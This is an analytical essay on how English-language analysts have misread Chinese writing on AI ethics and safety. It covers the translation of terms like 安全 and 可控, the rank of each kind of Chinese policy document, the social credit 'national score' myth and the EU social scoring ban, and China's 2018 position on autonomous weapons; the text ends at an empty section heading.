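# How outside analysts have misread Chinese writing on AI ethics and safety

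## The words, the documents and the translators

Chinese institutions publish a great deal about the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The Communist Party sets priorities, ministries write rules, standards committees write technical requirements, and scholars and companies add principles and proposals. Many of the foreign analysts who write about this material do not read Chinese. They rely on English translations, mostly of official documents, and on commentary based on those translations. As a result, some widely repeated conclusions about China and AI have been wrong. Some errors came from a single Chinese word with two English equivalents. In other cases, an analyst mistook a proposal for a law or put a Chinese text in an English category that did not fit it.

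### Four words and two camps

安全 (anquan) means both safety, which is freedom from accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is protection from attack or protection of the state. In everyday compounds, the context usually makes clear which is meant. 食品安全 is food safety, which concerns contamination, while 粮食安全 is food security, which concerns supply. Beijing defines food security as national self-sufficiency, according to Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a Berlin-based dictionary of Chinese political terms. The entry gives "national security" and "state security" as interchangeable translations of 国家安全 and places the Party's hold on power at the centre of the concept.

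Context often does not show what 人工智能安全 (AI anquan) means. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that it can refer to catastrophic risks from future systems, the cybersecurity of a model, or the control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Translators have disagreed even over the title of one standard. Specialists also disagree about which concerns lie behind the term. Sheehan has argued that official use of it has begun to include international worries about extreme risk, while China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about assuming that China and Western safety researchers fear the same things.

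Translators usually render 伦理 (lunli) as "ethics". *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) defines AI ethics, in English, as the study of how people should develop and use AI given its effects on wellbeing and on values such as autonomy and dignity. 伦理 can mean that too, but in official titles it also has an administrative sense. 科技伦理 ("science and technology ethics") also names a system of official rules and review committees, much as "research ethics" at a Western university brings to mind forms and a committee as well as moral philosophy. Another compound, 伦理规范 ("ethical norms"), appears in the title of a 2021 document on AI from an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology.

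可控 (kekong) means "controllable", and like the English adjective it leaves open who controls what. The *Lexicon* (2022) from DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, gives an example from outside AI. China's central bank promises users of its digital currency 可控匿名, "controllable anonymity". A wallet that needs only a phone number allows payments of up to 2,000 yuan each, larger payments require more identification, and the authorities can still trace a suspicious payment of any size. The state is the controller here, not the person paying. The bank's own English white paper translates 可控 as "managed", which DigiChina considers less direct. Technology policy uses the compounds 安全可控, "secure and controllable", and 自主可控, "independent and controllable" or "indigenous and controllable", for systems that behave as expected and without outside interference.

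治理 (zhili) is translated as "governance". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues use the English word for the practical work of ensuring that people use AI ethically, through regulation, standards or guidelines. Official Chinese usage covers more of what the state does. Human Rights Watch (2017) explains that 社会治理, "social governance", includes welfare and public services as well as control of citizens, and some cooperation with nongovernmental groups. Human Rights Watch's *Tibet*, a glossary of official terms, lists 综合治理 under both "comprehensive management" and "comprehensive rectification". Decoding China's *Good Governance* explains in detail that even "good governance" (善治) refers mainly to the Party's delivery of growth, welfare and order, whereas United Nations and European Union definitions add transparency and civic participation.

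治理 ("governance") can also mean clean-up, as in the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which list 11 types of illegal and 9 types of unhealthy information for platforms to deal with. Readers also have to check whether a sentence containing "AI" and "governance" is about the state governing AI or using AI to govern. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, wrote that the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for improving social governance, and that this has made public security a large driver of the country's AI development.

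Analysts carry categories from English-language debate into Chinese texts. Commentators often divide participants in that debate into an AI ethics camp, which concentrates on harms that already occur, such as biased sentencing algorithms and surveillance, and an AI safety camp, which concentrates on the possibility that far more capable systems will escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale. Some people in the ethics camp regard such scenarios as speculation that distracts from present injuries; people in the safety camp answer that precautions against a catastrophe have to be taken before it happens. Descriptions of China use the same division. Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), recalled a review of 20 or so large language models from Chinese laboratories. About half came with a section on ethics, governance and safety, mostly about bias, fairness and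 toxic content and seldom about artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

### Kinds of document

A sentence about AI risk carries different weight in a statute and in a professor's proposal, and in translation the two can look alike. The kinds of document that analysts most often cite run, very roughly, from more to less authority:

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
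|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The Central Committee of the Communist Party | Party members and officials, as political direction; courts do not apply it as a statute |
| Leadership readout | State media, after a meeting of top leaders | Nobody directly; officials take guidance from it |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone under Chinese jurisdiction |
| Ministry regulation | A ministry or a body of similar rank, alone or jointly | The people and companies within its scope |
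| National standard | The state's standards authorities | Companies, if the standard is mandatory; otherwise nobody by itself |
| Technical document | A standards committee | Nobody by itself, though regulators may rely on it |
| Expert committee principles | Advisers to a ministry | Nobody |
| Think-tank report | A research institute, often close to government | Nobody |
| Expert draft | Scholars, on their own account | Nobody |

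Party decisions and laws belong to different systems, so the order of the table is only approximate at the top. Ling Li, in *"Rule of Law" in a Party-State*, describes a "dual normative system" in which Party norms and state norms coexist. A Party decision gives officials a direction, but companies learn what they must do only when the legislature or a ministry turns that direction into a rule. Readouts are even less informative. They are official summaries of meetings, not transcripts, so their wording is deliberate and outsiders can't tell what else the leaders discussed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published English versions of several readouts from the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

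China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an official English text of the statute on lawmaking, explicitly ranks laws above the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and those regulations above the rules of individual ministries. A ministry's rule must implement a law or a State Council measure, and without a basis in one it may not add to citizens' obligations or reduce their rights. English writers commonly use "regulation" for both State Council regulations and ministry rules. Sheehan uses it for the first two Chinese rules aimed at AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

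A document's title doesn't reliably show its legal rank, because both the State Council and ministries issue "measures" and "provisions". The Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) recommends looking for the signed order at the front. An order signed by the premier means the document is an administrative regulation, and one signed by a minister means it is a departmental rule. A text with no such order is probably a "regulatory document" (规范性文件), often with "notice" or "opinions" in its title. It should not have the force of law, though subordinate officials may well follow it.

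Drafts can also mislead analysts. The legislature normally opens a bill to public comment for at least 30 days, and ministries circulate drafts of their rules too. Ding warns that the final text is often milder, citing the cybersecurity law's data localization requirements as an example. An expert draft is even further from becoming law. The Legislation Law lets official drafters invite or commission scholars to help, but a model law that scholars write unasked does not start a legislative procedure.

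Standards are harder to classify. China has national, sector, local, association and company standards, and all except mandatory national standards are voluntary, according to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*. The code on a national standard's cover shows whether it is mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T), a distinction the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* also makes. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, does most of the drafting for AI 安全 standards.

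A voluntary text can still become hard to avoid. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document, a rank below a national standard. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is meant to support a CAC-led rule that requires public-facing generative AI services to complete a filing (备案), which involves registering with the regulator and submitting a safety/security assessment. Companies are to use the document's method for that assessment, and the regulator may refer to the document when judging them. An analyst who dismissed it as non-binding would miss most of its practical effect. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) says it is unclear how closely companies follow such texts.

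Documents with no binding force can still show where official thinking is going. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that a standards roadmap shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Other texts are weaker evidence of official thinking. Sheehan classes the expert committee's 2021 ethical norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. The "AI Security White Paper" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) is a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. It is good evidence of what specialists near the government were discussing, but it does not by itself show a government decision.

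### Who makes the English versions

In a 2017 *Atlantic* interview quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that "the language issue creates a kind of asymmetry." Chinese researchers usually know English and can follow work published in it, he said, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to work from the Chinese AI community. Ding found the same pattern in the news, where Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two. More recently, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Western essays on advanced AI as freely accessible in China and covered by major technology and finance outlets. Chinese readers still make errors despite this access. Scholars at a 2019 workshop told ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues that Chinese perceptions of "the West" tend to focus on the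 United States alone.

A handful of organisations do most of the translation from Chinese into English. The Chinese state publishes English versions of many laws and some Party documents. These show how Beijing wants foreigners to read a text, but the standard text of a law is the Chinese one in the official gazette. China Law Translate, an independent website, publishes its own translations. NPC Observer's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* links to both the legislature's English text and China Law Translate's, so that readers can compare them. DigiChina names its translators. It credits four people with translating the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization's *14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatization* (2021) and two more with editing the translation.

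CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adds notes to its translations that can matter as much as the text. In its translation of the TC260 document, CSET notes that 境内, translated as "within" the People's Republic, excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. CSET also accepts translation requests, but the work takes time. Its English version of the TC260 document appeared five weeks after the Chinese. A draft standard on data annotation came out in April 2024, but CSET's translation of the draft did not appear until October 2025, six months after China had finalised the standard. In December 2025 CSET had still not found a public copy of the full final text.

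The choice of what to translate matters more than delay, because analysts abroad rarely read untranslated work. Tencent's research institute published a book in 2017 with deep analysis of AI ethics and governance, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note how little English-language coverage it received. Translators also focus on different subjects. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, follows frontier risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) leads with company safety commitments, frontier risks in standards plans and a senior official's warning about unchecked AI competition. CSET's summary of the generative AI standards stresses content that the Party finds objectionable. A reader who knew only one of these sources could form a confident but lopsided idea of what 安全 means in Beijing, even if every translation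 were accurate.

Ding's newsletter, *ChinAI*, draws on Chinese technology media and on essays by scholars and investors. One essay he translated, based on interviews with Tencent insiders, described the company's engineers working solely on better algorithms as "pitifully few", a detail no national plan would have contained. Machine translation now gives anyone a rough English version of a public Chinese page, but analysts still have to know that the page exists and how authoritative it is.

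### When a reading is misleading

A reading is misleading if it predicted or implied something that the full text or later events contradicted. A translation is not misleading just because it is debatable, nor is an interpretation just because other specialists reject it. The test applies only to claims definite enough to be proved wrong, so it excludes an analyst who only called a passage ambiguous.

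The old claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy is hard to reconcile with privacy disputes between companies and official action against intrusive apps. Ding described Tencent taking a quarrel with Huawei over user data to a ministry, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for failing data privacy standards. Ding's narrower claim, made in 2023, is better supported. He said that privacy concerns in China focus more on practical dangers, such as theft from a bank account, than on privacy as a civil right against the state, though he also pointed to Chinese scholars who defend it as such a right.

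## Social credit: a government plan read as a working national score

Chinese officials put much of the government's social credit plan into practice, but they never built a single score for every citizen. The plan is the basis for a better-known claim about Chinese data, that the government uses AI to give each citizen a score that decides who may board a train or borrow money.

### What the plan proposed

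Government bodies drafted the first blueprints for a social credit system in 2007, and a 2013 Party decision mentioned the idea in a single line. As quoted in China Leadership Monitor, the Party would set up a system "to commend honesty and punish dishonesty" (褒扬诚信,惩戒失信). Seven months later, the State Council issued its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), which lists the problems it is meant to address: food and drug scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic fraud. It covers four fields (government, commerce, society and the courts), with long passages on routine matters such as tendering and construction permits. By 2020, officials were to have basic laws and standards in place, credit records covering the whole of society, and working rewards and punishments.

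The "credit" in "social credit" covers a range of terms in Chinese documents on the system, from financial creditworthiness (征信) to honesty (诚信). English readers probably thought of a bank's credit score, which is a number.

Parts of the outline do read like a plan to rate individuals. It calls for credit records on every individual in the country. Officials are to record the "credit ranking" of lawyers, doctors, teachers, journalists, tour guides and others. They are also to evaluate how internet users behave online and record their rank. People who spread rumours online can go on a blacklist. Departments are to share their data so that those who break trust "meet with difficulty at every step".

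Jeremy Daum, a Yale Law School researcher who edits China Law Translate, reported in Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019) that neither the outline nor any other higher-level legal text on social credit mentions a national score. In 2014, an analyst could find good support in the outline for predicting that officials would keep files on everyone and grade many people by profession, but not for predicting that they would give each citizen a single number.

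### What officials built

*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from Stanford University's China research centre (SCCEI), sorts the results into four types: blacklists for serious violations of the law, a government-run financial credit report, commercial scores from technology companies, and schemes run by individual cities.

The courts started the first blacklist in 2013, a year before the outline. It names people who can obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay, but refuse to. Chinese courts could already limit these debtors' spending, so people on the list can't buy plane tickets or send their children to expensive private schools. Those penalties attracted most of the foreign attention, and Daum notes that they are essentially unique to the courts' list. Other agencies run lists for their own sectors and have agreed to act on one another's. A company on the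 food regulator's list for selling tainted food may have trouble getting a licence to trade securities.

MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, checked how much of this existed in practice. Its study *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, last updated in May 2022, draws on 1,456 national and provincial documents, about 1,000 city documents, and blacklist data from the 28 cities that Beijing had chosen as models. Just over 700,000 people and companies in those cities were on a blacklist, about 0.5 per cent of the combined population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries were for people who had defied a court judgment.

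The social credit system mainly targets companies. Regulators keep files on their permits, penalties and irregularities. The closest thing to a national grade is a four-level rating of businesses, from "excellent" to "poor".

Some cities do give residents a score. MERICS compares these schemes to airline loyalty programmes because joining is voluntary and a low scorer loses only minor perks. About 15 per cent of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5 per cent in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu. Each city calculates its score differently. Weihai decided to leave jaywalking and running red lights out of its formula, and a plan in Suzhou to penalise video gamers was never carried out.

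Social credit used little AI. City officials often worked with Excel and WeChat, and only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in various sector blacklists reached the central databases. Creemers, the Leiden scholar who translated the outline, calls social credit "fairly low-tech", but he had taken its ambitions seriously. According to AcaWiki's *China's Social Credit System*, a summary of an earlier paper of his, he described the basic aim as "cybernetic mechanisms of behavioural control", which would automatically confront people with the consequences of their actions.

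### How the single score reached the AI debate

China's own English-language media contributed a little to this misreading. When the outline came out, China Daily (2014) carried a report that the system would "assess individuals and government agencies", and *Credit Will Speak* (Yin, 2014), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, called it a "national social assessment system". These phrases are not false, and they don't mention a score.

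The scores came from large technology and finance companies, which the government had tentatively allowed to develop personal credit scores. Alibaba's Sesame Credit became so common that foreigners mistook it for the state system. Beijing later excluded the companies from the official project. In China Brief's *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, Daum blames early analysts for conflating the enforcement of regulations, a propaganda campaign about honesty, and these private scores. He adds that company spokesmen exaggerated what their scores could predict. As an example of the resulting picture, he cites an earlier China Brief article, from January 2017, that describes a system to "monitor, shape, and rate" behaviour with big data.

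By November 2018 the Western press had compared social credit to the television series *Black Mirror* and the film *Minority Report*, as China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) noted in introducing an interview with Daum. Writers on AI ethics began to cite social credit as a warning about where the technology could lead. Some described it correctly early on, including *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's effects on society. Its case study of social credit stated that there was no unified national score and that the data under evaluation did not include facial recognition or AI. But the "score" label persisted. Even ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who set out to correct the misunderstanding in 2020, introduced the subject as "China's social credit score (SCS) system".

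### The European ban on social scoring

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act included a ban on social scoring. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the draft ban covered systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, used to rate people's trustworthiness. It applied if the rating led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

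Many observers trace the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring to China. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, calls it "explicitly inspired by China". MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong* (2022) describes European and American lawmakers who believed that China assigned its citizens a kind of superscore. Grady, in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, makes the same point in arguing against extending the ban to companies. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that some in the debate thought the ban might target something that did not exist, while others thought it too narrow.

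This makes it likely that the myth helped the ban politically. It is weaker evidence that the myth shaped the drafting, because it comes from people commenting on the law, and the article itself names no country. The myth also doesn't make the ban a mistake, since a legislature can reasonably forbid something that nobody has built yet.

The final version of the article is no longer limited to public authorities. It covers the evaluation or classification of people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the same two tests as the draft, unrelated context or disproportionate treatment. In China's real system, a penalty in the securities business for an offence in the food business looks like treatment in an unrelated context. But much of that system would probably fall outside a European law on AI, because people do the work,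 such as a court clerk who adds a debtor to a list.

Other kinds of scoring continue in Europe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the official guidelines leave credit scoring, insurance risk scores and fraud detection lawful if they serve a defined purpose and follow the relevant laws. Genicot lists European bodies that score people to monitor employees or to detect welfare fraud and terrorist risks, and says the Act is not intended to prohibit these practices. Daum worried in 2019 that if China stands for the extreme, anything less invasive starts to look acceptable.

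### Governing with AI and governing AI

The first sentence of the 2014 outline places social credit within the "social governance system" (社会治理), in which the state governs society. Chinese also uses 治理 ("governance") for "AI governance," which English readers usually take to mean rules that restrain AI.

Both senses appear in the State Council's 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. One part proposes AI as an instrument of the state, making social governance "intelligent" (社会治理智能化) through its use in government offices, courts and city management. Under the plan, AI would also detect shifts in the mood of groups early to help keep society stable. Another part is about keeping AI itself under control. It commits China to "actively participate in global governance of AI", in the translation that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote, and to study shared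 international problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision".

A reader who searches an English version for "governance" will find both, and may count police technology as AI regulation or dismiss real proposals for AI regulation as surveillance. Social governance does not always mean surveillance, either. In March 2026, Xinhua's *China's top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* grouped a law on public health emergencies and another on infectious diseases under "social governance and public well-being".

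### Whether Chinese people approve

Western commentators often assumed that people in China put up with social credit because they cared less about privacy. Between February and April 2018, Genia Kostka of the Freie Universität Berlin surveyed 2,209 people aged 14 to 65, a sample representative of China's internet users by age, gender and region. She and her colleagues also interviewed 15 people at more length. In MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, she reports that 80 per cent of survey respondents approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer, better-educated and urban respondents.

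More than 80 per cent of respondents used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, which offered benefits such as rentals without a deposit. Only 7 per cent knew that they were part of a local government pilot, and even among those who lived somewhere with a pilot, only 11 per cent knew they were in it. The 80 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about a popular app than about blacklists.

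Kostka warns that some of the approval may reflect the difficulty of surveying people in an authoritarian state, where they may not tell a stranger that they dislike a government programme. She points out that half of the sample approved strongly, which suggests more than politeness, though frightened respondents could also report strong approval. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises research by Chuncheng Liu, who found Party members less likely than others to support the systems. If people were only displaying loyalty, one would expect Party members to be more likely to support them.

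Ignorance may explain public support for social credit better than fear does. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* describes a 2019 experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao with 750 students at three elite universities. The researchers told some students that the system could punish a drunk driver, some that it could punish a citizen who criticised the government, and some both; they told a control group neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about political punishment cut support by 12 per cent, and by more among students who got their information only from state media. Learning about the drunk driver made no difference. The team also read 646 state media reports on social credit and found that 2.8 per cent were negative.

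Other surveys have found unease. In a Chinese newspaper's poll that MERICS cites, 83.9 per cent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) compared attitudes to social credit and two other technologies in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, and concluded that earlier research had overlooked a small but significant group of doubters.

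### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu discuss social credit as part of a larger argument, in a paper that draws on a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. They argue that countries need to cooperate on some AI problems and that mistrust gets in the way. Part of that mistrust comes from mistaken beliefs, they say, so scholars should find and correct the mistakes that matter most. They expect disagreements to remain, but argue that not every use of AI needs a common standard and that people can accept the same rule for different reasons. Their example is human rights, which Buddhist and Western thinkers have defended from very different ideas about the place of human beings in the world.

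The paper claims that misunderstanding does more to undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreement, "than is often supposed". This could be true even if disagreement undermines trust more. Royer (2020), in *Research summary*, made the stronger claim that misunderstandings and mistrust are often more of a barrier than fundamental differences are. The paper can't support that ranking because it doesn't measure either one. It does show that a false belief about China was common in the press, in policy circles and in scholarship, and that people used it as evidence of alien values.

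The five also accept that "deep and fundamental disagreements" will persist over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and over how closely the civil and military sectors should work together. They list the use of AI to track Uighurs as a possible source of mistrust, and better translation would not remove it.

Corrections to the misreading of social credit can go too far. The paper quotes a comment that blacklists and widespread surveillance "already exist in democracies like the United States". They do, but Daum, who has spent years debunking the national score, stresses that China lacks the independent courts and free media that might limit abuse. He also says that the system mostly enforces existing law, but acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring because some of those laws restrict speech.

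MERICS also found officials going beyond the law. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Xu, Kostka and Cao report that at least ten local governments have written punishments for petitioners or protesters into their schemes. Separate police programmes, such as the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, carry out the most intrusive surveillance. Readers who learn only that the citizen score is a myth may think these programmes don't exist either.

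Accurate information does not necessarily increase trust. In the student experiment, people who learned something true about social credit liked it less. The case supports the paper's advice to correct misperceptions, but gives much weaker support to the hope that doing so will bring the two sides closer.

### Social credit in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government has tightened the rules over several years. In December 2020 the State Council's general office told officials that records, blacklists and punishments all had to follow the law, according to China Justice Observer. Draft lists from 2021, which Daum analysed, set out what information agencies may collect and which penalties they may impose. Under these drafts, fare-dodging and running a red light would count only in serious or malicious cases. The system is still active policy, and in March 2025 the Party and State Council general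 offices issued joint opinions on improving it.

China still has no general social credit law, although government bodies were circulating a draft for internal comment in December 2020. Xinhua's report on the legislature's plans for 2026 does not mention such a law, and neither does the longer list in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026), but news stories may leave out lesser items.

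Some writing about AI law still treats social credit as a working national score. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains the European ban as covering general-purpose scoring systems "analogous to China's Social Credit System". *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) contrasts the ban with China, where it says the authorities may link intellectual property violations to a person's "social score". The 2014 outline does tell officials to enter such violations in their records of broken trust, but the result is an entry in a file and possibly a blacklisting, not a score.

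## "Controllable" AI: control of suppliers, of weapons or of the machine itself

Readers of the Chinese word 可控 (kekong), "controllable", have to infer who is in control. Chinese officials applied it first to the technology that companies sell to banks and later to AI in general. Since 2021, official texts have also called for AI to stay "under human control", which is a different phrase in Chinese. Because loss of control is a central worry of the AI safety camp, people who read "controllable" in translation can easily mistake a sentence about procurement for one about runaway machines.

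### Banks and their suppliers

In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission issued guiding opinions on the technology that banks buy. A briefing on Mondaq, which carries law firms' notes, lists the state planning commission, the science ministry and the industry ministry as co-issuers. KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015) gives the full Chinese title, which refers to using 安全可控信息技术, "secure and controllable information technology", to strengthen the banks' network security. A second circular contained guidelines for 2014 and 2015.

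The circulars required each bank to raise the share of "secure and controllable" products in its systems by at least 15 per cent a year, and to reach at least 75 per cent by 2019. Another briefing on Mondaq lists the conditions for qualifying. For certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property, and the regulator had to receive the source code. Supply-chain risk also had to be "controllable", which on the briefing's reading might mean more local vendors. Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions* (2015) adds that suppliers apparently had to set up service centres and do research and development in China.

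The guidelines caused "a panic" among banks and vendors, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*, from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, predicted that the rule would shut foreign companies out of the market "almost without exception". SIFMA, an American securities industry association, and other financial groups objected to the demand for source code. Software licences normally forbid a bank to hand over its supplier's code, so the vendor could sue a bank that obeyed the regulator. The associations also warned that security threats change faster than rules that prescribe a particular technology.

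Foreign firms had good grounds for reading 可控 as pressure to buy Chinese. A regulator looking for hidden access in a program has a reason to ask for its source code, but can learn very little about its safety from the nationality of the patent holder. King & Wood Mallesons found a preference for domestic vendors in the rules, "though not in an express manner", and the first Mondaq briefing described both real distrust of foreign equipment and help for local industry. Bitkom's forecast went further than the text, because the target left up to a quarter of a bank's technology outside the quota and the ownership condition covered only some products.

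Several foreign trade groups asked Beijing to suspend the rules. A foreign ministry spokesman then said the authorities were amending them, but defended the aim of improving information security in banks. Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*, citing Reuters, reports that later in 2015 the regulator called in Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and other companies, told them it planned to bring the rules back, and asked for comments.

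This sense of the word remained in use after the bank rules ended. In its Chinese report on an April 2025 Politburo session, Xinhua (2025) used 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") to describe the basic hardware and software on which China wants to run AI.

### The leadership's formula of 2018

At a Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控, according to the readout. DigiChina translates this as "secure, reliable, and controllable", and Sheehan as "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The bank rules had joined 安全 and 可控 into a label for a type of product, but in the 2018 formula they are separate adjectives that describe AI itself.

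Sheehan notes that senior leaders used the formula for years. He concludes from the context that they were thinking more about national security and "sovereign control over AI" than about whether the systems were technically safe. Much of the readout fits his view. Xi wanted China's core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", and he spent most of the speech on research, industry and growth. A few lines before the formula, he called for the deep application of AI in public security.

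Later work by the expert who lectured the Politburo that afternoon, the Peking University computer scientist Gao Wen, points the other way. In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper on artificial general intelligence, which argued that a system able to improve itself repeatedly would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. But that paper came three years after the session, and the readout records only that Gao explained the issue and offered suggestions, with no sign that he raised this danger.

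### "Always under human control"

In September 2021 the expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Unlike 可控 ("controllable"), this phrase names a controller, 人类, meaning humans or humankind. Sheehan calls it the first hint that specific worries about frontier AI were reaching policy documents, though the norms were only soft law.

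The wording soon appeared in weightier texts. China's diplomats used it in a paper on autonomous weapons in August 2022. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wants for international governance, which includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan takes this as the top leadership's endorsement of the principle. The Initiative is stronger evidence than the 2021 norms, but both it and the weapons paper were written for other governments, so the principle may or may not guide China's own regulators.

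The three phrases differ as follows:

| Chinese phrase | Where it appears | Who controls | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | Bank technology rules, 2014–2015 | Chinese regulators and banks | Products, source code and suppliers |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | Politburo readout, 2018 | Unstated; the state, in Sheehan's reading | AI |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | Ethical norms, 2021; Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Humans, without saying which | AI |

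Even the last phrase leaves open which people have control. A system that obeyed a user, a company's engineers, an army officer or a censor would be under human control. An official who cares mainly about the state's authority over AI can therefore endorse the phrase as easily as a scientist who fears that nobody will be able to switch off a future system.

### The weapons ban of 2018

The 2022 weapons paper is part of a longer debate at the United Nations in Geneva. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its members have spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In a paper for a December 2016 meeting, China supported a binding protocol on such weapons, modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018, its delegation went further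 and said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

Campaigners counted this as support. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty, listed 26 states that backed the call to ban fully autonomous weapons, and China was the only major military power among them. But by the coalition's own account, the Chinese delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only", which would leave states free to develop and build the weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which Kania (2018) pointed out that week in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

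A few days before the announcement, China had circulated a position paper that described lethal autonomous weapons as having five features. The table pairs each feature with an ordinary design choice that would put a weapon outside that description.

| Feature | Meaning in the paper | A weapon falls outside if |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough payload to kill | It only scouts or jams signals |
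| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A person approves or supervises one step |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Its operators can recall it or shut it down |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It can tell a tank from a bus |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Its software stays fixed after launch |

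A weapon with four of the features would escape a ban that required all five. Once armed, an ordinary landmine kills soldiers and farmers alike without human involvement and can't be deactivated remotely, but the ban wouldn't cover it because it doesn't learn. A drone that chose its own human targets and improved with experience would also escape if its maker fitted a working off switch. Kania concluded that a ban on these terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise fully autonomous weapons that lacked one of the features.

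Commanders also have little use for a weapon with all five features, since it might attack their own troops and they could not call it back. Kania thought China's military especially unlikely to want one, because its command culture emphasizes central control and commanders are reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom. The military's 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon far more broadly than the diplomats did, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, whereas the diplomats' description excludes any weapon that distinguishes its targets.

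Kania suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate and allowed Beijing to appear to support a ban and to put pressure on democracies while continuing its own programmes. The texts fit her explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that China sincerely opposes uncontrollable weapons and wants to keep the controllable ones. Both explanations predict the same diplomacy, so the position papers can't be used to tell which is right.

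The report that China backed a ban described the announcement accurately, but it misleadingly implied that Beijing might accept limits on weapons it was developing. The position paper already contradicted that.

### China's weapons papers and UN votes since 2018

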